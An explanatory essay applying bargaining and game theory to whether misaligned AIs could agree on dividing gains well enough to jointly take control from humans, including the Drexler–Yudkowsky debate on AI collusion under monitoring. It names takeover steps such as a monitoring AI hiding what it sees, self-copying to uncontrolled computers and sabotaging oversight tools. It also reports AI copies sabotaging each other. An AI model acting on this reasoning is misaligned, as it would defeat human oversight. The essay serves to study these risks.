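# Would disputes over dividing the gains stop misaligned AIs from defeating humanity together?

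## The question and the ideas it rests on

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Competing companies are building many AI systems, and two misaligned ones may want different things. Much of the older writing on the danger from misaligned AI is about a single system, far ahead of all others, that takes control of the world alone. If no system could defeat humanity alone, several would have to do it together, and at some point they would have to settle what each of them gets.

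The smallest version of the problem involves two misaligned AIs, A and B, and humanity. A wants to fill the universe with one kind of thing, B with another, and humans want neither. The two AIs can take control from humans if they work together, but not alone. Would a dispute over dividing the gains stop them from working together?

One answer is no. Under human control, two misaligned AIs would each get almost nothing they value, while after a joint victory even the smaller share of the universe would be enormous. Each therefore prefers any AI victory to a human one, and they can settle the division after they win. The 2023 essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* adds a way to do this. AIs clever enough to write down their own goals exactly could build a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs, and hand it all their resources. Humans could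 not join such an agreement, because they can neither specify their own values exactly nor check whether a machine has them. No AI would have a reason to help them do so, since each additional party would claim part of the same universe.

The opposite answer, that disputes over the gains could stop the AIs, starts from the same facts. To use a weighted sum, they must first agree on the weights, which are what they dispute. Each AI also knows that the other will no longer need its help once humans are out of the way, so each has a motive to settle the terms before either acts. If they cannot agree, the alliance may never act. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), argues that intelligence alone does not remove this kind of obstacle, and that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could still have failed to bargain their way out of the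 Cuban missile crisis.

### Five terms

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defines misalignment as a mismatch between an AI's goals and the goals its designers want it to have. For example, an AI that a company built to run a chip factory is misaligned if it now values chips for their own sake, no matter how much this harms people. Under this definition, misaligned AIs may or may not share goals with each other.

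The *division* is who gets what after an AI victory, and each party's *share* is the part it gets. For example, A's share might be 60 percent of the reachable galaxies and B's 40 percent.

The *disagreement outcome* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes it as whatever would follow if the parties stopped cooperating. For A and B, the simplest case is that humans stay in control and both AIs keep working for them. Bargaining theory measures each party's gain from a deal against this baseline.

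An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per party, in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

*Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which equilibrium the parties end up in when there are several and they rank them differently. The textbook example is the Bach or Stravinsky game, also called Battle of the Sexes. Two friends want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather attend the other's choice together than their own choice alone. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. Drivers can easily agree on a side of the road if they talk, since hardly anyone minds which side it is. Agreement is harder for the friends because they care which concert they attend, and if they have to buy tickets separately,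 they may well end up at different ones.

### Why a shared interest in agreement does not guarantee one

Suppose two AIs each value the whole universe at 100, a part of it in proportion, and continued human control at 5. Both then prefer any division that gives each of them more than 5% of the universe to no deal, so one AI's share could be anything from 6% to 94%. Their shared interest in ending human control doesn't determine which of these divisions they choose. If they valued human control at 1 instead of 5, an alliance would be more attractive, but they would also have a wider range of divisions to argue over.

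Political scientists have studied this puzzle in war. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) showed that under very broad conditions some negotiated settlement exists that both states would prefer to a costly and risky fight. The puzzle is why they fight anyway. Powell compares it to an older puzzle about strikes, which also cost both sides something that a deal could have saved.

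Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, applied the puzzle to advanced AIs. Clifton wrote the part on causes, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which calls a conflict costly when all the agents involved would have preferred some other available outcome. By this definition, A and B are in a costly conflict if they fail to ally because they can't agree on the shares, even if neither harms the other. The cost falls on the AIs. Humans, who are not among "the agents involved", would welcome the failure. Clifton traces costly conflict between rational agents to three causes, setting aside some edge cases he thinks implausible.

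One reason bargaining can fail is that one side has private information and a reason not to reveal it. In a strike, the union does not know how much the firm can afford. The firm would say it couldn't afford much whether or not that were true, so the union stays out to test the claim. Similarly, if two misaligned AIs, A and B, were bargaining, B could overstate how content it is under human control to get a bigger share from A. A might then assume B is bluffing when it isn't.

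Another is the inability to commit. Suppose two strangers agree by message on the price of a used bicycle. Whoever sends first, the money or the bicycle, risks getting nothing in return, so without a go-between the sale may fall through even though both want it. Neither can make a *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe its maker will carry out. Similarly, A can promise B 40 percent of the gains from victory, but B has reason to doubt that A would still share them if A came out of the fight stronger than B.

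The remaining cause is *miscoordination*, in which the parties fail to match their choices even though all of them would have preferred some match. Clifton's main example is incompatible commitments. For example, two siblings inherit a house, and before they have spoken, each irrevocably instructs a lawyer to sign only for 60 percent of the sale price. The demands add up to 120 percent, so the house goes unsold.

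That need not be stupid. Suppose each sibling can demand either 60 or 40, and any unclaimed remainder goes in fees. A sibling who demands 40 gets 40 whatever the other does. A sibling who demands 60 gets 60 if the other demands 40, and nothing otherwise. So a sibling who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to demand 40 does better on average by demanding 60. If both think so, both demand 60 and get nothing. Neither lied or broke a promise, and each made the best choice given a mistaken belief about the other.

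Fearon's account has no place for this case because, as Clifton points out, it assumes that the parties find their way to an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. Clifton assumes only that each party maximizes its expected payoff, and that does not put the parties in any equilibrium at all. The dispute over the division lives in this gap. (The word itself varies between authors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, keep "miscoordination" for agents that fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, and call it conflict when the goals differ. Clifton's wider use is the one that fits two AIs with different goals.)

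### What better commitment and disclosure can fix

AIs might be able to deal with private information and doubtful promises in ways that people can't. An AI could copy itself and let its counterpart inspect the copy. If full inspection would expose a dangerous weakness, the copies could inspect each other and report back only the facts that the bargain needs. Strong AIs would often reveal their strength voluntarily because they gain by showing it. The next-strongest would then reveal theirs to avoid being taken for weaker, and so on, until any AI that reveals nothing is assumed to be weak. To make promises more reliable, several AIs could build a *joint successor*, a new AI that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals or enforces their agreement. Each AI would then need to trust only the successor, which they had all checked, rather than the other AIs.

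Clifton sees limits to these approaches. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or design a successor. Building a more transparent successor may also take time, which a rival could use to pull ahead. And some facts about how willing a very complex system is to fight may be impossible to verify without running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

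Timing also makes an alliance against humans difficult. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* grants that the AIs could not build their successor while humans are still around, so until they win, B has only A's word that a fair successor will follow. The essay also grants that, on an ordinary causal view of the choice, each AI could try to sabotage the successor during construction so that it favors its own goals. It replies that humans sometimes manage to make treaties, that superintelligent AIs would surely do as well, and that cryptography may offer guarantees. This is a reasonable case that the commitment problem can be solved, but it falls well short of showing that the AIs can ignore the problem.

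Miscoordination could still happen even if the remedies worked perfectly. The siblings could already commit perfectly, and their trouble arose because neither could back out. Full knowledge of each other's finances would not have helped, because each had to choose a demand without knowing the other's, and disclosure can reveal a commitment only after it has been made. Clifton warns that a greater ability to commit could make this kind of conflict more likely.

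Coordination is easy when one party moves first and the other sees it. If I know my friend is already at the Bach concert, I go there too. Torges accepts that a visible first move brings coordination, at least under idealized conditions. But the first mover gets the outcome it prefers, so each AI has a reason to bind itself early, and if both hurry, each again chooses without seeing the other's choice. Repeating the game does not solve the problem, because a party may give up agreement in one round to win a better one in the next.

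The AIs could try to agree on a fair procedure for dividing the gains, but Torges answers that every procedure favors somebody, so choosing one is another dispute over division, as is choosing how to choose it, and so on. He allows that sufficiently reasonable agents might deliberate their way to a rule both can accept, but doubts that AI development is sure to produce such agents. Clifton mentions a partial remedy, in which the parties build fallbacks into their commitments. If their demands clash, they go to a second bargaining process, and if that fails, to a third. The regress argument shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. People split things in half and toss coins every day without an infinite regress. How often intelligent parties fail in practice has to be settled by evidence.

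A little of that evidence exists for current systems. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. The copies soon began to sabotage one another, so their common origin did not prevent conflict. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the peaceful runs, though, the copies asked a human to step in, which AIs plotting against humans could not do.

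### Two questions to keep apart from this one

Whether advanced AIs will be misaligned and whether misaligned AIs could win if they were united are separate questions. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has argued that united AIs could defeat humanity even with abilities no better than human, because they could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources. His argument assumes that the AIs coordinate with one another against humans, which someone could doubt while accepting the rest of the argument.

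Joe Carlsmith writes in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that a story of coordinated takeover must explain why the AIs are able to coordinate and why doing so is in their interest, given that a deal among AIs with different values usually shrinks what each one gets. It must also explain why they chose this alliance over others, including one with some group of humans who keep a real share of power. He compares this to asking why a large group of people doesn't band together to steal everything Bob owns. Ethics and the law are part of the answer, but the theft would also be hard to organize, each thief would get little, and there is no particular reason to target Bob.

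A failed alliance would not by itself make humans safe. Carlsmith distinguishes coordinated takeover from uncoordinated takeover, in which several AIs escape human control independently, without helping each other or expecting help. AIs that bargain badly may also fight, which Torges thinks could in the worst cases lead to human extinction. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to an AI takeover would be in getting AIs at different companies to coordinate. He still expected humans to be in great trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

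## Two AIs that must choose between two plans

Suppose two AIs, A and B, can defeat humanity only by carrying out the same plan, and two plans would work. Plan X gives A 0.7 of the gains and B 0.3, and Plan Y reverses these shares. If they choose different plans, humans win and both AIs get 0. Each has to choose without seeing the other's choice. In the table, A's share comes first.

| | B backs X | B backs Y |
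|---|---|---|
| **A backs X** | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs Y** | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.7 |

This is the Bach or Stravinsky game with the universe at stake. There is one equilibrium in which both AIs back X and another in which both back Y, and the payoffs don't favor either.

In a third, symmetric equilibrium, each AI chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the plans. Let q be the probability that B backs X. Then A gets 0.7q on average by backing X and 0.3(1 − q) by backing Y. These are equal when q = 0.3, so B backs its favorite, Y, with probability 0.7. By the same calculation, A backs X with probability 0.7. Both choose X with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and both choose Y with the same probability, so they match 42 percent of the time. Each AI's expected payoff is 0.21 × 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.21.

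Randomizing gives each AI an expected 0.21, but either could have had 0.3 by conceding, as long as the other knew about it. Conceding in secret gains nothing, because if A switches to Y while B goes on randomizing, B chooses Y only 70 percent of the time and A still expects 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A wider gap between the shares makes both AIs worse off. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, each AI insists on its favorite plan 90 percent of the time, so they match only 18 percent of the time and each expects 0.09.

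Still, 0.21 may be enough to motivate an attack, since an AI that values life under human control at 0.05 would rather try than do nothing. The dispute would then make attacks fail rather than prevent them.

The AIs may not reach even this equilibrium. Like the siblings with the inherited house, each may insist because it thinks the other is likely enough to give way (here, more than 30 percent likely). If both insist, the attack is certain to fail. Clifton describes a related difficulty he calls the prior selection problem. Someone commits to carrying out a threat, expecting the target to take it seriously and give in. The target thinks a bluff is more likely than the threatener assumed, and refuses. The threat is then carried out and both lose. In Clifton's model, this cannot happen if the two start from the same estimate of how likely the commitment is to be real.

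### When the AIs reason alike

So far, each AI has guessed at the other's choice and treated it as independent of its own. But A and B might run on the same underlying model or have had very similar training, in which case A's choice is evidence of B's. This is called *decision correlation*, and in some games it lets players succeed where they would otherwise fail.

The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts a twenty-person version from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. All twenty participants get the same letter and may not talk to one another. Replying "C" raises everyone else's payoff by $2, while replying "D" raises only the sender's own, by $5. Whatever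 the other nineteen do, D leaves the sender $5 richer than C would, but if everyone follows that reasoning, each gets $5 instead of the $38 each would get if everyone sent C.

Now suppose the letter also says that all twenty people think alike about odd puzzles like this one. Each person's own choice of C or D is then a reason to expect more of the others to choose the same. Exact copies would all make the same choice, so they only have to compare $38 with $5. Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*.

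It is controversial. An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its choice brings about. One participant's choice of letter doesn't affect anyone else's, so such an agent sends D even to its own copies. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also counts what its choice is evidence for, so it sends C to its copies.

Some current AI systems reason superrationally. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them, as a percentage, how similarly the other player reasoned. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model but the oldest defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, usually reasoning that it had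 no causal control over the other player. However, the models were poor judges of what counts as similarity. Of five models tested further, only two discounted scores said to come from comparing random coin tosses, and even those two sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100 percent.

Kundu and colleagues also prove that exact copies that reason this way in a symmetric game must all follow whichever rule gives them the best outcome when they all follow it. A game is symmetric if the players have the same options and could swap places without changing anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is symmetric, the copies must all cooperate.

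To apply this to A and B, we have to describe their options in a way that fits both. "Back my favorite" and "concede" work, but "back X" doesn't, because X is good for one and bad for the other. If both back their favorite, A backs X, B backs Y, and humans win. If both concede, A backs Y, B backs X, and humans win again. The AIs succeed only if one insists and the other concedes, which can't happen when both follow the same fixed rule. Perfectly correlated AIs with a fixed rule therefore do worse than unconnected AIs choosing at random, which sometimes match.

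The game of Chicken shows that this failure depends on what happens when both sides give way. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. As with the AIs, the best result for either driver requires the two to act differently. According to *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017), superrational drivers both swerve. Both drivers then survive, whereas the AIs lose everything if they both give way.

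They can improve on this by making the shared rule random. Suppose each AI insists with probability p, using its own coin. They match when one insists and the other concedes, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and each expects a payoff of p(1 − p). The best value of p is one half, which makes the AIs match 50 percent of the time and gives each an expected 0.25. That is more than 0.21, but it is stable only because the AIs' choices of p are correlated. If A thought B would toss a fair coin regardless of what A did, A would do better by always backing X, with an expected payoff of 0.35.

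In *Superrational types*, however, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) find no superrational solution to Battle of the Sexes, with or without randomizing, when the options are described by event rather than by whose favorite they are. In the equilibrium where both players randomize, one picks boxing with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, so they are not following the same rule. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric games but assumes there are no ties, so it doesn't cover the two-plan game, where both ways of failing to match give the same payoff.

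How the AIs describe the choice to themselves may also matter in practice. In the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), language models coordinated extremely well when rewarded for taking the same action, but lagged behind humans when rewarded for taking different ones. To settle on the same plan, two AIs must give the same answer if they think of the plans as "X" and "Y", but different answers if they think of them as "mine" and "yours".

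### A coin both can see

If A and B both see the same coin toss and treat heads as X and tails as Y, they match every time, and each expects 0.5 before the toss. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it. Any public random number would work, such as the last digit of a stock's closing price tomorrow.

An agreed label works just as well. For example, the AI with the earlier release date could get its favorite plan. If neither knows yet which was released first, each again expects 0.5. Once they know, one gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3, which is still more than the loser would expect from flipping separate coins.

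Oesterheld uses another of Hofstadter's puzzles to show how much a label can help. Twenty people receive a letter, and if exactly five of them reply, those five get a billion dollars each. Otherwise nobody gets anything. If everyone follows the same random rule, the best one is to reply with probability one quarter, which succeeds about 20 percent of the time. If each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back, the group can succeed every time by having the people with numbers 1 to 5 reply.

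But everyone has to agree on that rule before turning the letter over, because someone who has already seen a 12 might prefer a different one. Oesterheld illustrates this with two agents who will share control of a cake machine. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Before they learn which flavor the machine makes, giving equal weight to both their interests is fair. Once they learn that it makes vanilla, the same rule gives all the cake to the vanilla lover, and the other would have done better with no deal. He concludes that agents should bind themselves before they learn such facts. A and B already know which plan favors whom, so any label one of them proposes will look suspicious to the other.

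A coin avoids that suspicion as long as the game is symmetric. Suppose instead that plan Y wastes some of the gains, leaving A with 0.3 and B with only 0.5. A fair coin now gives A an expected 0.5 and B 0.4. A coin weighted two to one toward Y gives each about 0.43. An AI that cares about the total would always pick X, which wastes nothing. Each of these rules is defensible, but the AIs rank them differently. Stastny and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, point out that fairness standards can rule out plainly unreasonable equilibria in such games and still leave reasonable ones to disagree about.

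Oesterheld calls the general form of this the compromise problem. If three correlated players hold different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and have different tastes, infinitely many exchanges would leave all three better off. Even if all three reason identically, their situations differ, so a player who gives away a slice of strawberry can't tell how much vanilla to expect in return. He proposes that everyone maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's interests, with weights that give each party equal gains. But he leaves open how to measure the gains, and formal bargaining rules require similar choices.

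Clifton points out that two teams of developers might each train AIs to be fair, but by different measures. Each team's AIs might get along well among themselves but can still clash with the other team's, because the two groups are following strategies from different equilibria. His remedy is for developers to coordinate before deployment, but nobody would do that on behalf of misaligned AIs at rival companies. However, Kundu and colleagues cite several findings that models from different laboratories behave very similarly, including in strategic decisions, so their measures of fairness may be similar too.

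The 50 percent figure for separate coins also depends on the AIs having only one try and no way to communicate. If they can exchange proposals before they attack, a mismatch only delays them. Each tosses its coin, announces a plan, and tosses again if the plans differ. The chance that they have matched is 75 percent by the second round and 94 percent by the fourth. Even if every failed round carried a 10 percent risk that humans would discover them, they would agree on a plan before being discovered about 91 percent of the time. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld described much the same procedure as the best symmetric solution for two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. The procedure requires the AI whose coin came up "concede" to accept 0.3 when it could hold out for 0.7. Unlike unconnected AIs, correlated AIs have a reason to accept, because each can take its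 own holding out as evidence that the other would do the same.

### Reading each other's code

Two AIs could still fail to agree on a plan even if they could inspect each other's programs and did not have to guess. Earlier work showed that programs able to read one another can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But as Oesterheld and several colleagues explain in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the same openness supports many other equilibria, including some much worse for everyone than the ordinary ones, and so it "can make the problem of equilibrium selection very difficult". In the two-plan game, each AI could submit a program that backs its own favorite no matter what it reads, and the two programs would then clash like the siblings' instructions to their lawyers.

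Their alternative is to show the players only a single number that measures how differently their programs behave. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a suitable measure of difference, this leaves one best result, which gives both players the same payoff. The proof requires that each player's action add a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The two-plan game doesn't meet that condition, because backing X is worth nothing unless the other AI backs it too.

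An example in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* is close to the situation of A and B. Each of two players can defect, or can cooperate in either a tough or a soft way. If one is tough and the other soft, the tough one gets 3 and the soft one gets 1. Two soft players get 1 each, and two tough ones get 0. Knowing how similar they are leads both to cooperate, but doesn't determine which of them gets the 3. If "cooperate" means joining the attack on humans, the AIs agree to join but still have to settle who gets more.

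As in another example, the player who knows less about the other can do better here. If A can foresee what B will do and B knows it, B can insist on Y, and A will foresee this and concede. Both AIs then choose the same plan, but A is worse off for having better information, so each AI has a reason not to be the first to predict the other's choice.

Oesterheld made this point more generally on AXRP, saying that more ways of reaching good equilibria often mean more equilibria, which typically makes things harder. He was fairly optimistic about games with one clearly best equilibrium, and more worried about very asymmetric games with many equilibria. Like Torges, he didn't expect capability alone to help, because an agent can be very good at responding to others and still end up in a bad equilibrium with them.

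In *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Abram Demski argues that games like this are the normal case. Real situations that look like a Prisoner's Dilemma usually involve repetition, reputations or contracts, which can make cooperation stable once everyone expects it. The result resembles a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing and would have done better to catch a rabbit. Demski adds that in practice there are several stags, and the hunters prefer different ones.

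Demski's illustration is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Alice cooperates only two-thirds of the time and threatens to defect forever if Bob ever does less than cooperate fully. If Bob complies, she averages 2⅓ and he averages 1⅓, which is still more than he would get from permanent defection. But Bob can make the same threat, and if their demands are incompatible, both defect forever. Demski concludes that "most collective action problems are bargaining problems". One reader checked this claim against five textbook examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma and judged that it held for four. The exception was advertising, where the law restricts what rival firms may say to each other. Five examples are weak evidence, but closely monitored AIs could, like the advertisers, be unable to bargain.

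### Leaving the division until after the attack

A and B may not have to agree on how to divide the gains before they attack, whereas Demski's hunters must agree on a stag before they set out. Suppose the two-plan game is unchanged except that the attack is now the same act whoever gets what, and the AIs divide the gains after humans have lost. Suppose also that they fight over the division, that the fight destroys 40 percent of the prize, and that each is equally likely to end up with all of what remains. That leaves 0.6, so each expects 0.3. The attack goes ahead because this is better than the 0 they get if humans win.

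It is also better than the 0.21 or 0.25 they could expect if they had to match plans without a common signal. The prospect of a wasteful war between the victors does little to protect humans. If each AI valued human control at 0.05, the war would have to destroy more than 90 percent of the prize before they preferred to leave humans in charge, although an AI that expected to lose the war might well stay out of the takeover.

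The remaining game is a Stag Hunt with one stag. An AI that attacks alone fails, so each wants to attack only if the other does, but both agree that attacking together is the best outcome. Two AIs that reason alike can each expect the other to see this, so the correlation between their decisions makes success more likely. In the two-plan game, the same similarity guaranteed failure under a fixed rule.

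So a dispute over the division hinders the AIs only when they must settle it before they can act together. Many useful steps toward a takeover don't require a settlement. An AI that monitors another can keep quiet about what it sees. Both can copy themselves to computers their developers don't control, or do deliberately poor work on tools for overseeing AIs. Each of these steps weakens humans however the AIs later divide the gains, even if they have never discussed it.

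Putting off the division doesn't help the AIs agree on a plan if the plan affects who will be stronger afterward. Suppose A and B still expect to fight over the prize later, and the fight still destroys 40 percent of it. But plan X runs through factories that A controls and gives A a 70 percent chance of winning that fight, while plan Y does the same for B. The expected shares are now 0.42 and 0.18 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, so this is the original game with every payoff cut by 40 percent. In the random equilibrium, the AIs still choose the same plan only 42 percent of the time, and each expects about 0.13 of the prize. The choice of plan still largely determines who gets the prize. This problem comes up repeatedly in a slow takeover, because someone has to control each new data center or weapons plant.

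An AI may also insist on agreeing terms before the victory because its partner won't need it afterward. And the AIs can't put off dividing the gains if their plan is to build a successor together, since they divide the gains when they choose how much weight the successor gives to each AI's goals.

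## The debate over twenty superintelligences

Two AIs would put off dividing the gains only if they preferred an uncertain contest with each other to life under human control. In 2022, several people argued online about whether AIs would have that preference. The debate began with a proposal for using superintelligent AIs that nobody yet knows how to trust.

The proposal came from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his books on nanotechnology. Suppose a company has several superintelligent systems that answer questions. It wants their help, for example in finding flaws in a plan for making AI safe, but suspects that any of them might lie. The obvious precaution is to have some systems check the others' answers. The usual objection is that the checkers would side with the liars, so the whole group would act as one deceptive AI.

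In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler calls the belief that such systems will inevitably collude "ill-founded". Collusion gets harder as the systems grow in number and variety, and developers control both. They can train the systems on different information, have some propose answers while others look for faults, and limit which systems exchange messages. They can also put each question to a fixed model that has no memory of earlier questions, so that systems don't build up a history together. Above all, they can arrange the work so that one honest critic is enough to expose a lie.

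A simple calculation shows why that last condition matters. Suppose each of twenty systems decides independently whether to go along with a lie, and does so with probability 0.9. The lie succeeds only 12 percent of the time if all twenty must go along with it, but almost always if any ten are enough. One commenter made a similar point about dictators, who keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. The result also depends on the systems deciding independently. Twenty copies of one model given the same question would all lie or all refuse, so the lie would succeed 90 percent of the time. Drexler accepts this and would often count several copies as one source.

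### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave what he called the standard argument against expecting AIs not to cooperate. He imagined twenty entities far smarter than their builders, each of which would do better if all cooperated than if all defected. He thought it arrogant of the builders to expect defection. The entities might find a strategy nobody had foreseen, or use a fairly obvious one, in which each models the range of AIs it could be dealing with and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return.

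Drexler did not think this bore on his proposal. He said people were dismissing promising approaches to safety because they assumed collusion, and he wanted something close to a theorem before giving them up. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would get a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences surely includes one that would betray the rest, but said developers can choose only among the systems their training methods produce. He could also believe that fairly weak systems would fail to cooperate, but he asked how they would save the world from stronger ones built six months later. Drexler answered that the weak systems could first help humans design and build strong defenses.

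Drexler and Yudkowsky were defending claims that don't directly conflict. Drexler's claim requires only that one arrangement of systems work. Those systems may have no preference about who rules the universe, because he has in mind tools that perform a task and stop, though he doesn't assume they are any less intelligent. Yudkowsky was describing agents with far-reaching goals, which are the ones that might ally against humans. Drexler's conditions would reduce these agents' opportunities to collude more than their motive. Developers also may not impose those conditions. As another commenter objected, companies will probably run many of their models over the internet because that is profitable, and today's language models learn from much the same text.

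In his reply, Yudkowsky assumes that the AIs have already agreed on how to divide the gains. He treats "cooperate" as a single option, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But twenty AIs that had defeated humanity could divide the universe in countless ways that would leave all of them better off than mutual defection. An AI that found one of these divisions would still have to get the other nineteen to accept it over divisions they preferred.

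### The coin flip

Another participant, jacob_cannell, disputed that the AIs had anything to gain by cooperating. In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, he argued that misaligned AIs seek power for the sake of random long-term goals and are therefore misaligned with each other as well as with humans. In the 2022 exchange, he wrote that two AIs that each want to rebuild the universe in their own way are in a strictly zero-sum contest, and that any alliance between them will last only until one can overpower the other.

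A commenter called TekhneMakre replied to him, and Yudkowsky endorsed the reply. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have unrelated goals, and neither cares what happens to the other's project. Each values its own rule over the universe at 1 and the other's rule at 0, the same as being switched off by humans, because its own project fails either way. If the AIs do nothing, humans have time to decide to switch both off. If they defeat humanity together and then flip a coin for the universe, each expects 0.5, so both prefer the alliance.

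The AIs do not have to share any goal for this to work, as long as each considers losing to the other AI no worse than losing to humans. The coin doesn't have to be fair either. If the alternative is certain shutdown, A would accept a 1 percent chance of ruling.

The argument fails in a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, that total is zero. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

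| | A rules | B rules | Humans switch both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated goals** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Exactly opposed goals** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the goals are exactly opposed, the coin gives each AI an even chance of 1 or −1, which averages 0. Each also gets 0 from shutdown, so neither has a reason to join. With unrelated goals, the payoffs total 1 if either AI rules and 0 if neither does. Rescaling either AI's payoffs cannot make those totals equal, so the game is not constant-sum, and both AIs can gain at once.

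jacob_cannell accepted this for the game as TekhneMakre had set it up, but said it was the wrong game. Somebody will end up with the universe, he argued, so the long-run outcomes are that A wins, B wins or humans win. If each party cares only about its own victory, the three payoffs always add up to 1.

That is a constant-sum game among three parties, and two of them can still gain by joining forces against the third. Suppose two AIs, A and B, and humanity each start with a one-in-three chance of winning. If A and B eliminate humanity and then flip a coin, each AI's chance rises to one in two, and humanity's falls to zero. His prediction that the allies will later turn on each other may be right, but it doesn't give them a reason to spare humanity.

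TekhneMakre also pointed out that a war between the AIs would use up resources that both wanted. jacob_cannell expected the AIs to fight over Earth, and thought the losses would be trivial compared with a whole galaxy. If so, the case for the alliance is stronger, because a later fight between the victors would use up very little of what they stood to gain.

### When the gamble stops being worth it

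TekhneMakre compared the coin flip with being switched off. But an AI may place some value on life under human control and a negative value on a rival's rule. Suppose A values its own rule at 100, human control at 5, and B's rule at −20, perhaps because B would destroy things that A wants to keep. The coin flip is then worth half of 100 plus half of −20, or 40. A joins because this is well above the 5 it assigns to human control.

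A joins because the gamble is good enough on average, even though it would rather live under humans than under B. So AIs can unite even if they don't all prefer any AI victory to a human one, a preference that people who expect them to unite often assume. But the alliance is less secure without that preference. If A learned before the attack that B would end up in charge, it would do better to warn the humans, since it values B's rule at −20 and human rule at 5. An AI that valued B's rule at 6 would still help B win.

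If B's rule is worth −90 to A, the coin flip is worth 5 and A is indifferent about joining. More generally, if A has probability p of ending up in charge and values B's rule at L, it gains by joining when 100p + (1 − p)L is more than 5. The table gives some results, assuming B's values mirror A's.

| Value of the rival's rule | Value of a fair coin flip | A's chance of ruling that both AIs would accept |
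|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.5 | Any |
| 0 | 50 | 5 to 95 percent |
| −20 | 40 | 21 to 79 percent |
| −50 | 25 | 37 to 63 percent |
| −90 | 5 | Exactly 50 percent |
| −100 | 0 | None |

The more the AIs dislike each other's goals, the fewer terms they can both accept. This leaves them less to haggle over, but a small difference in strength can then rule out an alliance. At −50, an AI with a one-in-three chance of beating its partner should stay out of the alliance.

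Strongly opposed goals can therefore stop the AIs from cooperating. Yudkowsky said that an AI might have an incentive to defect if its goals were the exact opposite of another's. With a fair coin, the goals have to be exactly opposed only if human control is worth nothing to the AI. If human control is worth 5, it is enough for the other AI's control to be worth −90, and if human control is worth 30, −40 is enough.

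jacob_cannell thought developers could easily create such opposition on purpose, since a goal of making paperclips can be turned mathematically into a goal of preventing them. Yudkowsky thought this would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training gives. Yudkowsky's view seems more plausible, because developers in this scenario have already failed to give their AIs the goals they intended. Reversing the reward during training is simple, but they could hardly count on that to reverse the AI's goal.

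A decent life under human control can also keep an AI out of the alliance. At −20, A stays out if human control is worth more than 40 to it, and humans might try to offer it that much. But A has to believe that the arrangement will last. If life under humans is worth 60 to A while it continues, but A sees an even chance that they will soon switch it off, the expected value is only 30, and A joins the attack.

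An AI may also stay out because it has little chance of beating its partner. jacob_cannell claims that one AI will eventually grow strong enough to overpower the other. If both can predict which one, the weaker AI's chance of winning may fall below the 21 percent it needs at −20. If neither can tell, each may put its chance near one half and take the gamble.

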